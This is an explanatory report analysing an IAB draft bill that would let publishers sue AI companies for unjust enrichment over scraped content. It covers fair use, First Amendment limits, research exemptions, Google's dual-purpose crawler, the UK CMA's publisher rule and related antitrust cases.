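The IAB draft, released seven weeks later, would let publishers avoid both of Stein's holdings. Section 301 displaces only state law and leaves rights under other federal laws alone. If Congress created a federal claim for unjust enrichment, Section 301 would not displace it, even though the claim closely resembled copyright.

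The draft would also triple the damages a liable company owes if it ignored robots.txt, whether or not the file blocks access. Under such a law, Ziff Davis's allegation that OpenAI had reprogrammed its bot would have been strong evidence.

S. 2367, the Senate bill that the IAB adapted, proposed a federal claim five months before Stein ruled, so the dates alone don't show that the ruling prompted the draft.

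A federal claim would avoid the section 301 problem, but an AI company could still argue that Congress did not mean to punish copying that federal copyright law allows as fair use. The draft therefore needs its separate clause overriding section 107.

### Earlier attempts to protect news

News organisations have been making a version of the IAB's argument for more than a century. Their greatest success was *International News Service v. Associated Press*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1918.

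During the First World War, Britain and France barred the International News Service (INS) from sending reports over their cables. INS copied Associated Press (AP) stories from public bulletin boards and early editions of newspapers on the East Coast, then telegraphed the news to its customers further west. Because of the time difference, some customers could publish as early as AP's own members. INS belonged to William Randolph Hearst, whose company is now an IAB member and campaigns against scraping.

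AP had not copyrighted its stories, and nobody can own the facts in them. The court still ruled for AP, because INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". The right it recognised applied only against a competitor, and only while the news was fresh enough to sell, so a reader could still repeat the news to anyone.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that knowledge and ideas are "free as the air to common use" once their creator has shared them. He also thought Congress was better placed than judges to create a new right, because it could investigate the consequences and set limits. The IAB can answer the second objection because it is asking Congress to act, but the first is harder to answer, and AI companies make much the same argument today.

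The 1918 decision rested on federal judge-made law, most of which the Supreme Court abandoned in 1938. The right then survived only in some states, including New York, and section 301 later displaced most of what was left.

In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that a state could still protect "hot news", but only under five conditions. The National Basketball Association (NBA) had sued over a Motorola pager that displayed basketball scores during games, using reports from people who watched or listened to the broadcasts. The NBA lost, mainly because Motorola's side had paid to collect the scores itself and so was not free riding.

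The IAB draft would require much less of a publisher:

| Condition for a "hot news" claim | Would the IAB draft require it? |
|---|---|
| The publisher spent money gathering the information | No |
| The information is time-sensitive | No |
| The defendant is free riding on the publisher's work | No separate proof |
| The two compete directly | No, although a "substitutive" summary is one ground for liability |
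| Free riding threatens the existence or quality of the publisher's product | No |

The last condition of the "hot news" test is close to Cohen's warning that few ad-supported publishers will survive. A publisher relying on that test would have to prove something similar in court. The IAB draft would not require this proof, so only Congress would need to be convinced.

The Second Circuit narrowed the claim again in *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall* (2011). Investment banks researched companies and sent their clients stock recommendations before the market opened. A financial news site learned of these and published them, which gave investors less reason to trade through the banks. The judges accepted that this could hurt the banks' business but ruled for the site, because the banks had made the news by issuing the recommendations and the site had used its own staff to find and report it.

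A chatbot that fetches an article is in a weaker position than that site, because it relies on a publisher's reporting and does none of its own. But publishers still haven't been able to use state law against AI companies. In April 2025, Stein dismissed misappropriation claims by the *New York Times* and the Daily News group against OpenAI and Microsoft because section 301 displaced them.

The IAB draft is narrower than the 1918 decision in one respect. AP won a right over facts, while the draft covers only copyrighted material. Suppose a newspaper spends six months discovering that a mayor took bribes. That fact is the most valuable part of its article, but nobody can copyright it. If a chatbot reported only that fact, the newspaper might have no claim under the draft.

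### Is the AI company's gain unjust?

In an ordinary unjust enrichment case, the hardest thing to prove is usually that the defendant's keeping the gain would be unjust, because people benefit from one another's work all the time. A café beside a popular cinema may get most of its customers from the films, but it doesn't owe the cinema anything.

American courts generally treat a gain as unjust only if the defendant has no adequate legal basis for keeping it. This makes Hahn's point about fair use less decisive. Unjust enrichment has no fair use defence, but if copyright law allows the copying, a judge could conclude that the company is entitled to what it gained.

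The IAB draft declares AI companies' gain unjust, so a court would not have to decide whether it is. Congress can define a wrong this way, as it does in many other laws. But calling the gain "unjust enrichment" then does little to justify the result, so the IAB has to persuade Congress that these gains are unfair.

The draft's best argument is that AI companies free ride on publishers, who pay to produce an article while the AI company keeps the customer. An AI answer can take a reader whom the article would have attracted, whereas a café that benefits from a nearby cinema doesn't take away the cinema's customers.

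That argument is convincing for AI answers, because summaries reduce clicks, but less so for training. A model that learned how to write from millions of pages may never take a reader from most of the sites that published them. A publisher can still complain about the licence fee it didn't get, but that complaint faces Chhabria's objection that no fee was due unless the law already required one.

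AI companies can also point out that learning from published work is ordinarily free. A journalist can read a rival publication for years, become a better writer and take some of its readers without owing it anything. Copyright law does not protect facts, ideas or style, because almost all new work depends on them.

Publishers have two good replies to this comparison. A journalist can learn without copying millions of articles, and no journalist can answer millions of questions a day. The scale makes the possible harm much greater, which is a good reason for Congress to consider treating AI companies differently, but it doesn't mean that every site whose pages were used in training has lost something.

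The history of search complicates the fairness argument. Publishers let search engines copy their pages for free, expecting readers in return, so they evidently didn't consider copying by bots unfair in itself. The law of unjust enrichment can accommodate a complaint that those readers stopped coming, because someone who provides a benefit in return for something that never arrives can often recover the value of that benefit.

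How well that argument works depends on the company. Google still sends publishers visitors, though fewer than before. Chatbots and AI search tools send far fewer. At TollBit's latest rate, 100,000 of their answers would bring publishers 270 visits, worth about $4 at the hypothetical site's ad rates.

A publisher that let bots crawl its site before ChatGPT appeared probably expected them to list its pages in search results, and had little reason to think about AI models. It can fairly argue that it never agreed to training as part of that exchange. But lack of agreement alone doesn't make a gain unjust, since a journalist who learns from a rival's work doesn't ask permission either.

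The case for calling an AI company's gain unjust is strong when an AI answer replaces a visit to the publisher's site, and much weaker when the company only trains a model on the page. The IAB draft treats the two cases alike. A version that covered only answers would be easier to defend as fair, but it would pay publishers nothing for the articles that AI companies used to build their models.

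## Can Congress set fair use aside, and who else would be affected?

The draft declares an AI company's gain unjust, and section 4(a) is meant to stop the company from defending its copying as fair use. The Act "shall supersede" section 107, the fair use rule, and "shall preempt any state laws regarding intellectual property ownership". Congress wrote section 107 and can amend it. But the Supreme Court treats fair use as a protection for free speech, so a law that removes it could face a constitutional challenge. The strength of that challenge depends on how much section 4(a) limits fair use, which the IAB left unclear.

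### Two readings of section 4(a)

On the narrow reading, a company sued under the new law could not raise fair use, but the doctrine would otherwise stay as it is. On the broad reading, fair use would disappear from copyright law. A critic who quoted a novel in a review, or a newspaper that printed excerpts from a politician's memoir, would then have no fair use defence if sued for infringement. The broad reading would therefore hurt the publishers the IAB wants to help.

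The IAB almost certainly meant the narrow reading, and a court would probably adopt it, because judges are reluctant to read a huge change in the law into a minor clause. But section 4(a) isn't limited to claims under the Act, and there is an argument for the broad reading. Section 107 provides only that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", and unjust enrichment is a different claim. MediaPost found it unclear why section 107 would apply to such a claim. If it doesn't, the clause would seem unnecessary on the narrow reading, and a judge might wonder whether Congress meant something more. The clause still has some purpose on that reading, though, because it would stop defendants from arguing that a gain from lawful copying cannot be unjust. The law firm Miller Canfield (2025) expected S. 2367, the Senate bill that the IAB adapted, to make the fair use defence "meaningless" by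 creating a new federal claim.

When MediaPost asked about conflicts with existing law, Hahn replied that "this draft bill supersedes the Copyright Act" wherever the two are inconsistent. This supports the narrow reading, since a critic's right to quote a novel doesn't conflict with a law about bots. But his answer goes further than the bill's text. Section 4(a) names only section 107, and the Copyright Act has other limits, including section 102(b), which leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, and section 108, which lets libraries and archives make some copies. The IAB could settle the matter by adding a sentence saying that section 107 is not a defence to a claim under the bill.

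Section 301 limits only state law, so it would not block the new federal claim. But section 4(a) would displace some state laws, including some unrelated to scraping. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an Arkansas law on who owns the material that AI systems generate, and similar bills that failed in Iowa. The Arkansas law concerns ownership, so the IAB draft would probably override it. Ordinary contract law would probably survive, as would a state law that only required bots to identify themselves.

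### Fair use and free speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but copyright restricts speech by stopping people from repeating someone else's words. The Supreme Court has reconciled the two by pointing to limits within copyright law that leave people room to speak.

One limit on copyright is that nobody can own facts or ideas. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a telephone company sued a rival that had copied listings from its directory. The company lost because copyright protects only original material, and an alphabetical list of names and numbers isn't original. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires originality, so the work that went into compiling the list didn't matter.

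Fair use is the other limit. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a law that added 20 years to existing copyrights. It reasoned that no further First Amendment review was necessary when Congress "has not altered the traditional contours of copyright protection". In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the court upheld a law that restored copyright in foreign works such as Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*, which Americans had been free to perform without paying. It identified the traditional contours as fair use and the freedom to use facts and ideas, neither of which the law had changed.

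The IAB draft would explicitly override one of those protections, fair use. So Congress could not rely on the argument that spared the two earlier laws from review, though the new law might still survive review.

Scholars disagree about how much freedom Congress has. In *First Amendment Constraints on Copyright After Golan v. Holder*, Netanel (2013) argues that Congress may not "eviscerate" fair use without violating the First Amendment. In *Eldred's Aftermath*, McJohn similarly concludes that *Eldred* leaves room to review new kinds of copyright protection. Smolla (2012) explains that free use of facts isn't enough because a critic or reporter sometimes has to repeat the exact words under discussion.

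By contrast, Melville Nimmer, whose 1970 article drew attention to the conflict between copyright and free speech, thought at the time that the extent of fair use was entirely up to Congress and that copyright would be constitutional without it. Netanel notes that Nimmer later called fair use a vital safeguard, so his earlier view gives the IAB only weak support.

The IAB has better support in the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). A computer scientist and an inventor had challenged the federal law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, arguing that it stifled fair use. The court rejected the challenge, writing that fair use has "some constitutional pedigree" but that Congress is free to change its contours, as it had done before. Justice Joseph Story recognised abridgment, or shortening someone else's work, as a kind of fair use in 1841, but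 Congress gave copyright owners the exclusive right to abridge their works in 1909.

The 1909 precedent helps the IAB, since an AI summary is much like an abridgment. But Congress removed only one kind of copying from fair use that year. Even on the narrow reading, the IAB draft would remove the fair use defence from every claim it creates, including a claim over an AI answer that quotes two sentences of an article to point out a mistake.

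If a court did review the law, it would probably treat it as a rule that applies regardless of the speaker's message. As Netanel explains, such a rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Keeping publishers in business should count as an important interest, since the Supreme Court has called copyright an "engine of free expression". The draft's breadth would be harder to defend, because it covers training, where the evidence of harm is weak, and Congress could instead target AI answers that replace a visit to the publisher's site.

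The IAB could reply that the draft regulates what bots do, not what anyone says. In *Green*, the judges compared the ban on breaking digital locks to a ban on trespass, a passage that the Association of American Publishers highlighted. The comparison is weaker for the IAB draft because fetching a page without consent creates no liability by itself, and whether a company owes anything often depends on what its AI system writes.

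Netanel shows that when private lawsuits threaten speech, courts often uphold the law but protect some speech from it. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court left libel law in place but made it much harder for public officials to sue their critics. A court could likewise let publishers sue over AI summaries while protecting answers that quote an article to criticise it. On the narrow reading, this seems more likely than a ruling against the whole law, but on the broad reading, the whole law would be at serious risk of being struck down.

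### Can Congress go beyond the copyright clause?

Congress also needs a constitutional power to pass the law. The copyright clause lets it give authors exclusive rights in their writings "for limited Times". The IAB draft uses the language of a separate clause, which lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. It is unsettled whether Congress can use its commerce power to avoid the limits on its copyright power.

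The Justice Department considered this question in 1998, after the House passed a bill to protect databases. The bill, which Congress never enacted, would have let anyone who spent heavily on collecting information sue others who took a substantial part of it and harmed the market for it. As in the IAB draft, the remedies included triple damages, the defendant's profits and legal fees.

The Justice Department's *Constitutional Concerns Raised by the Collections of Information Antipiracy Act* (1998) concluded that the copyright clause could not support the bill, because the bill protected unoriginal facts like those in *Feist*. The department found no clear answer on whether the commerce power could support it. The Supreme Court had ruled that Congress cannot use that power to avoid the constitutional requirement that bankruptcy laws be uniform, and Congress might likewise be unable to use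 it to avoid the limits on copyright. But federal law protects trademarks under the commerce power, and in 1987 the court upheld a law giving the US Olympic Committee control over the word "Olympic". The 1918 ruling for the Associated Press had also protected news without relying on the copyright clause.

The department thought a law against direct competitors was much more likely to survive than one that also covered non-commercial uses by potential customers. This was legal advice to the White House, not a court ruling, but it is useful because the two proposals are so similar.

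The IAB draft is easier to defend constitutionally than the 1998 bill because it covers only copyrighted material, so a publisher's right to sue over an article would end when the copyright did. Congress might even be able to pass most of it under the copyright clause. In *Golan*, the Supreme Court held that Congress may promote knowledge by encouraging people to distribute existing works as well as create new ones, and it deferred to Congress's judgment about how to do so. A law meant to keep articles available online fits that reasoning.

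The main difficulty is that the draft could in effect protect facts. It covers AI output made "using any covered content", which could include an answer that takes only the resting time from a pizza recipe. Liability for that answer would weaken the rule that copyright does not protect facts. In *Golan*, the Supreme Court relied on both that rule and fair use as protections for free speech.

Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, discussed AI news summaries in *Written Response to Questions from the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025), before the IAB released its draft. He compares an AI system to a second newspaper that reports facts first published by the *Washington Post*, and says neither infringes copyright if it copies only the facts. He accepts that a summary can infringe if it copies the article's original expression.

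A court would probably avoid the constitutional problem by reading the draft to exclude answers that contain only facts. This reading would make the law less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge but much less useful to news sites.

### Archives and open datasets

The draft applies to "any person" who uses a bot in one of the ways it lists, so it could affect organisations that have little in common with OpenAI or Google.

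A web archive saves copies of pages so that people can see what a site used to contain. If "exploit" covers only AI training and AI summaries, which is the better reading, an archive that does neither would owe nothing. But if the ground for suing based on a site's terms also covers copying without AI, a site that forbids copying could sue. A company that had deleted an embarrassing statement might then sue the archive that kept it. The research exemption would probably not help, because keeping an archive isn't academic research.

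If section 4(a) removed fair use generally, the archive could also lose that defence in ordinary copyright cases. Section 108 would still allow some copying by libraries and archives, but only as a defence to copyright infringement. The IAB draft has nothing like the Copyright Act's exemptions for libraries and teachers. The Justice Department criticised the database bill for the same omission in 1998.

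Open datasets raise a harder problem. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose index OpenAI drew on, collects pages and lets others use the copies. If an AI company trained a model on those copies, a publisher could sue Common Crawl because its bot fetched the pages and the visit eventually led to training. Common Crawl could reply that it did not send the bot "to exploit" the pages, as the draft defines the word. If the publisher won, the non-profit could owe money while the AI company, which sent no bot, might owe nothing. If Common Crawl won, AI companies could keep using its new copies without paying. Neither result makes much sense, and Congress could avoid both by making liability depend on who trains the model.

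### Would the research exemption work?

Suppose a public health researcher at a university wants to compare how local newspapers covered drug overdoses. Her bot collects 20,000 articles, and an AI system summarizes each one so she can sort them by theme. Most of the newspapers probably haven't consented, and the AI summaries could make her liable, so she would need the exemption for non-commercial academic research. That exemption applies only if the content is "anonymized" and "no monetization occurs".

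Removing the names of people who died would protect their families and might not affect her results. But if she also had to remove the newspapers' names, she could no longer compare their coverage.

The rule on monetization is just as unclear, because the draft doesn't specify who must avoid making money or for how long. The researcher might publish her dataset for free, and a company might build a paid product from it two years later. She might also write a book about her findings. A newspaper could argue that either counts as monetization, even though she earned nothing from the original project.

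Simpler models exist. *Green* describes a 2021 federal rule that lets certain researchers break digital locks on e-books to analyse large collections of text, but only for scholarly research and teaching. The 1998 database bill allowed non-profit research unless it harmed the market for the collection. A test like the bill's would suit the IAB draft better, because the newspapers' legitimate concern is that the summaries might replace their articles.

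Commercial research has no exemption. A company that used AI to find and summarise local reports of faulty car seats would need permission from every newspaper it used, even if its only aim was to warn parents.

### People with disabilities and other readers

Lee counts wider access to creative tools, including for people with disabilities, among the public benefits of AI. The IAB draft has no exemption for accessibility tools. If a blind reader asks an AI assistant to open an article and describe its photographs, the reader is exempt as an individual user, but the assistant's developer could be liable for the description. The publisher may have lost nothing, especially if its own page had no description of the photographs. A court might award very little, but the developer could still have to pay the publisher's legal fees.

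The law could help or harm other readers. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, by Public Knowledge, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, warns that the contest between publishers and AI crawlers is making the web "more closed for everyone". The group cites a finding that more than 88% of top-ranked US news outlets block AI crawlers. But if the law made those restrictions enforceable, publishers might have less reason to put articles behind paywalls, which would benefit people who read the articles themselves.

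People who rely on AI answers could lose information. If the only newspaper covering a town council refused consent, an AI assistant might answer questions about the council from weaker sources.

### Could only rich companies afford to pay?

The most serious economic objection is that requiring licences would protect the largest AI companies from competition. In its September 2026 filing in the *New York Times* case, the Justice Department argued that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. Mike Masnick agrees in Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026). He argues that a ruling against fair use "locks in" the biggest companies and wipes out everyone else, particularly developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also expects such a ruling to damage text and data mining for research.

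Both were writing about copyright law, not the IAB draft, and Public Knowledge was discussing earlier bills. It warned that S. 2367 would make the United States the most restrictive place in the world to develop AI, because developers would need consent in advance. That criticism largely applies to the IAB draft too, since its main consent rule comes from S. 2367. But the IAB draft also lets companies accept terms that software can read, which should make permission easier to get. Discussing the IAB draft, the lawyer Paul Ragusa told Digiday that the technology industry was concerned about losing access to training data, particularly because the draft would override fair use.

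At $2 per article, the price in the earlier example, a start-up with $20 million could license ten million articles if it spent nothing on staff or computers. A billion articles would cost $2 billion, which few companies could pay. Most web pages would probably cost far less, but a start-up would still have to find out who owned them and what terms applied.

The draft would make this problem worse because it probably wouldn't cover training that ended before it took effect. Established companies could keep selling models trained on pages they never paid for, while a new competitor would need licences for similar material. Even a modest fee would favour the companies whose scraping led to the proposal.

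Publishers reply that AI developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and that nobody expects a chip maker to give away its products because a start-up has less money than Google. McLaughlin makes the general point in *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* that "licensing isn't an innovation tax."

Digital Content Next's *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech* (2025) uses the competition argument against a technology lobby's case for treating all AI training as fair use. The publishers' group called that a "blank check" for Silicon Valley's biggest companies. Like McLaughlin, it was not writing about the IAB draft. Free scraping can also distort competition, because an AI company that buys licences has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a publisher that pays reporters has to compete with AI summaries of its own articles.

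The fees would probably be small compared with spending on AI infrastructure, which also supports the publishers' case. Public Knowledge reports that publishers hope for a licensing market of up to $30 billion within a decade, while infrastructure spending is estimated at $7 trillion. Even if AI companies paid $30 billion every year, ten years of fees would equal only about 4% of that spending. But the low overall share doesn't help a small developer that has to pay before it has any customers.

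The publishers' reply is more convincing for AI answers than for training. If companies paid a fee for each answer, their total fees would rise with use, so a company with 1,000 users would pay much less than one with a billion. Training fees are usually due before a model earns anything, and a developer that gives its model away may never earn enough to cover them. Congress could exempt small developers from paying for training, but a large company could then build its products on an exempt developer's model unless the law also covered that use.

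## Why does the draft penalise bots that serve both search and AI?

Many publishers want Google to list their pages in search results without summarising them, but Google uses the same bot for both. Section 3(c)(2) of the IAB draft would triple the damages a liable company owes if it "conflates the function of a search bot with that of a scraping bot", even through negligence. Digiday called it a "safe assumption" that the clause targets Google, an IAB member, because no other company combined the two functions. By December 2026, a British regulator had made Google let publishers refuse AI summaries and stay in search results, while the IAB's text was still a draft.

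### One bot for two jobs

Googlebot fetches pages for Google's search index, and AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same copies. According to an industry estimate used by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, and Google's other bots made less than 8%.

Publishers can write rules for Google-Extended in robots.txt, as they would for a bot. According to Google's documentation, it only controls how Google uses the pages that its existing bots fetch. Publishers that disallow it keep their pages out of the training of future Gemini models and out of answers in the Gemini app. AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use those pages, because Google treats both as part of search.

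Before 2026, publishers had no good way to stay out of AI Overviews. A tag called "nosnippet" kept a page's text out of the summaries, but also removed the preview under its ordinary search link, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026). The other options were to add a "noindex" tag, which removes a page from search, or to block Googlebot. If a publisher blocks Googlebot, its pages can still appear in the results, but Google can show little more than their addresses.

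Few sites could afford to block Googlebot. AI summaries would cost the hypothetical site about $1,125 of its $15,000 income. Blocking Googlebot to avoid them could cost it as much as $7,500, because half its page views begin with a Google search. So letting Googlebot in doesn't show that a publisher is happy with the summaries.

### The setting Google added in 2026

In February 2026, a senior Google executive called a separate opt-out from AI summaries a huge engineering challenge, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google began testing one in the UK on 3 June. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had made the setting available worldwide by the end of August.

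Publishers now have several controls, and each does a different job:

| Control | What it keeps Google from doing | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Reading the page | The site loses its normal search listing |
| "Noindex" tag | Showing the page anywhere in search | The site loses its visitors from Google search |
| "Nosnippet" tag | Using the page's text in AI Overviews | The ordinary search preview disappears too |
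| Google-Extended | Training Gemini on the page or using it in the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use it |
| New AI search setting | Using or linking to the page in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's news feed | Training can continue unless the site also uses Google-Extended |

On the help page for the new setting, *Search generative AI control*, Google promises that opting out won't affect a site's ranking in the rest of search. But sites are included by default, so a small publisher that never hears of the setting stays in the summaries.

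Opting out also may not bring readers back. Google warns that content from other sites will still appear and "may appear similar to yours". If the cooking site opts out, Google can take the resting time for pizza dough from another recipe. The reader still gets an answer without visiting the cooking site, which has also lost its link in the summary. Recipe sites might all gain if they opted out together, but a site that opts out alone probably gains nothing. The only newspaper covering a town council is in a better position, because Google has nowhere else to get the information.

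Before the setting launched, the researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argued that an opt-out would be "ineffective" because it would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them a meaningful choice. They seem right about the business models of sites with many close substitutes. But the setting does let publishers withhold their content from the summaries without leaving search, which they couldn't do before.

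News sites that opt out might also lose links in Top Stories, Google's box of links to news articles, because Google sometimes puts that box inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, found it there in 15.5% of the US results it tracked that had a Top Stories box. When Search Engine Journal reported the figure, Google hadn't confirmed whether opting out would remove those links.

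Publishers also had little data for weighing these drawbacks. Google's reports originally showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how often people clicked. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google added clicks on 1 December 2026.

### What the British regulator required

The CMA can set rules for a company it has designated as having "strategic market status", and it gave Google that status in search in October 2025. It proposed a rule on AI and publishers on 28 January 2026, five days before the IAB released its draft, and adopted the final version on 3 June.

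The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers and AI training, both in search and in products such as Gemini. Google can't lower a site's search ranking for refusing. It must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on clicks. Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026.

Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. At present a publisher can exclude a whole site or a section of it. With page-level control, a newspaper could let Google summarise its match reports but not its investigations.

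Publishers won one important change during the consultation. The January proposal would have let Google keep using withheld pages to fine-tune the models behind its search summaries. Publishers warned that this was a loophole, and the final rule closes it, although Google doesn't have to remove pages it has already used.

Google complained that the rule could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". It also accused publishers of free riding, as the IAB accuses AI companies. Google argued that if publishers could refuse training separately, they could get traffic from AI answers while withholding the material that makes those answers possible. The CMA didn't require that separate choice for products outside search, such as Gemini.

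Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google run separate bots for search and AI, which the IAB's clause would also encourage. The CMA considered this about as effective as better settings but more expensive. A second bot would cost each site only a little, but those costs add up across the web. Separate bots would also not guarantee that Google respected publishers' choices, because it could still pass pages from its search bot to its AI systems, so a regulator would have to check what happened inside Google either way.

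If Google used separate bots for search and AI, publishers could see in their own traffic records what it was collecting for each purpose. They could also block the AI bot themselves instead of relying on a setting that Google runs. For a small site that doesn't keep such records, the setting is probably just as useful.

The British rule has two large gaps for American publishers. It covers only what Google shows to people in the UK, and no American law stops Google from withdrawing the setting elsewhere. It also doesn't make Google pay anyone. The CMA expects publishers to negotiate better deals now that they can refuse, and has said it may take further steps if they can't. Some publishers told the regulator that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave, which would weaken their threat to refuse.

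### Penske's lawsuit and the European investigation

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Deadline*, sued Google under antitrust law in September 2025. Its main theory was "coercive reciprocal dealing", according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*. Penske alleges that Google used its control of search traffic to make publishers supply content for its AI without payment.

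At a hearing in the case, Google's lawyers called AI Overviews a "product improvement" and the old exchange of pages for visitors a "vague historical course of dealing", Search Engine Journal reported. Google also argued that AI Overviews is part of search and that publishers who dislike the arrangement can leave the index. Google's June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, describes the company's AI features as "designed to help people find and visit great websites".

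Penske answered that rivals such as OpenAI and Perplexity pay for content that Google gets for free because of its search monopoly. Publishers can also cite Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which the summaries reduced visits to websites. Google's new setting also weakens the company's argument, since it shows that Google can list a page in search without using it in a summary.

At the hearing, Judge Amit Mehta seemed sympathetic to Penske. According to Jason Kint, who attended and runs the publishers' group Digital Content Next, Mehta said the situation "all seems really unfair" and that Google had built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers". Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

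On 30 September 2026 he nevertheless dismissed the case, along with a similar one by the education company Chegg, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, 2026). One of his main reasons, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), was that publishers' expectation that Google would send them readers in return for their pages wasn't an agreement that antitrust law protects. In March, Mehta had dismissed another antitrust suit against Google, by the owners of local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi (Law360, *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*, 2026).

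Mehta acknowledged the financial pressure on publishers but wrote that antitrust law was no substitute for legislation. This helps the IAB's case for going to Congress. Under the IAB's draft, a publisher would have to prove only that Google had used the publisher's content without consent in one of the ways the draft lists, not that Google had a monopoly or had broken an agreement.

The European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google imposed "unfair terms and conditions on publishers and content creators", as Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, put it in remarks quoted by DW. It is also examining whether Google's access to web pages and YouTube videos disadvantages rival AI developers. The Commission can fine companies and order them to change their behaviour, but European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible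 anticompetitive conduct in online content use* notes that the investigation has no legal deadline.

### What counts as a search bot?

The IAB draft doesn't define "search bot" or "scraping bot". Its definition of "bot" covers indexing, retrieval and data mining without separating them. A court would have to distinguish search bots from scraping bots at a time when Google answers many searches with AI by default.

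"Conflates" is also ambiguous. It could mean using one bot for both jobs, or describing one kind of bot as the other. Google could argue for the second meaning, because it openly tells publishers that its AI features use pages from its search index. But another part of section 3(c) already penalises inaccurate descriptions of bots, so a court would probably choose the first meaning so that this clause isn't redundant.

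Google could then repeat its argument from the Penske case that AI Overviews is part of search. If so, Googlebot serves only one purpose and does not conflate two. A publisher would reply that an AI summary is a ground for liability under section 3(a), so fetching pages for summaries must be scraping. The publisher has the better argument, but it is weaker against Perplexity. Perplexity's search engine exists to give AI answers, so the bot that builds its index could count as either a search bot or a scraper.

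The clause also applies whether or not publishers have a choice. Googlebot would still serve both purposes after a site opted out of AI summaries, so Google could owe triple damages if it then trained a model on the site's pages without consent. The new setting wouldn't protect Google from claims by sites that had never used it, because the draft requires a clear act of consent and Google includes sites by default.

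Congress could instead triple damages only when a company makes AI use a condition of appearing in search. That would address the publishers' actual complaint without requiring courts to classify bots, and it would give other search companies a reason to offer a similar setting.

### Which approach would help publishers soonest?

| | IAB's triple damages | British rule | Antitrust case |
|---|---|---|---|
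| Status in early December 2026 | Draft | In force, with page-level control due in March 2027 | Penske's suit dismissed; EU investigation opened in 2025 |
| Who has to act | A publisher, by suing | The regulator | A publisher or the European Commission |
| What a publisher could get | Money and possibly a court order | A way to refuse AI use and stay in search | Money or a change in Google's conduct |
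| Main weakness | Unclear terms and slow lawsuits | No payment | Hard to prove and slow |

The British rule is clearly faster than the IAB draft. Google began testing its new setting just over four months after the CMA's proposal. The regulator probably deserves much of the credit, since Google started with British sites on the day of the final decision. Even if Congress had passed the IAB draft on 5 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until June 2027. Publishers would then have had to sue and win before Google owed them anything.

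The threat of damages could still change Google's behaviour sooner than a judgment would. Googlebot visits a huge number of sites, and whether it conflates search with scraping is the same question for all of them, which would make a class action easier. If one succeeded, the damages could be far greater than the cost of running a second bot.

American antitrust law already provides triple damages to plaintiffs who win. Penske's difficulty was showing that Google had broken the law at all. The IAB draft would make that easier, but a publisher that mainly wants to stay in search and out of AI summaries would achieve that sooner under a rule like Britain's. Congress could require a setting that lets publishers make this choice, and reserve triple damages for companies that ignored it.

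## What has happened in Washington since?

Ten months after the IAB released its draft, no member of Congress appears to have sponsored or introduced it. Publishers have instead lobbied for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would penalise some bots that hide their identity but would not make AI companies pay for content. That bill reached the House in July 2026 and the Senate in November.

### The search for a sponsor

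The IAB needs a member of Congress to introduce its bill, and Axios reported that the group planned to secure a sponsor. In February, Hahn told Digiday that the IAB had sent its draft to Senate staff and key members of Congress and was arranging meetings to explain it.

There is no sign that anyone accepted the offer. In late November, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reviewed the main federal proposals on AI and copyright. It included S. 2367, the Senate bill that the IAB adapted, but not the IAB draft.

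Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would gain little by replacing their bill, S. 2367, with a version written for publishers, because it already creates a right to sue over AI training and also protects personal data. They would otherwise be the obvious sponsors for the IAB's proposal.

Lawyers doubted from the start that the draft would become law. Aaron Rubin told Digiday that members propose thousands of bills a year and very few reach the president. He said Washington seemed to want less regulation of AI companies, and he expected the draft to face "significant headwinds in Congress". Paul Ragusa, of the law firm Baker Botts, expected resistance from the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan aims to reduce regulation.

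Rubin saw state laws as a possible alternative. More than 20 states passed privacy laws after California did, and publishers could try to repeat that. But the IAB draft is badly suited to this approach. If a state let publishers sue for unjust enrichment over copied articles, AI companies would argue that section 301 of the Copyright Act displaced the state law, as it displaced Ziff Davis's claim against OpenAI. States have more freedom to require bots to identify themselves, because that rule doesn't depend on who owns an article.

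Rubin also mentioned voluntary rules, such as those of the Digital Advertising Alliance, which many advertising companies have agreed to follow. AI developers have no similar agreement on robots.txt, and the IAB has little influence over companies it doesn't list as members, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

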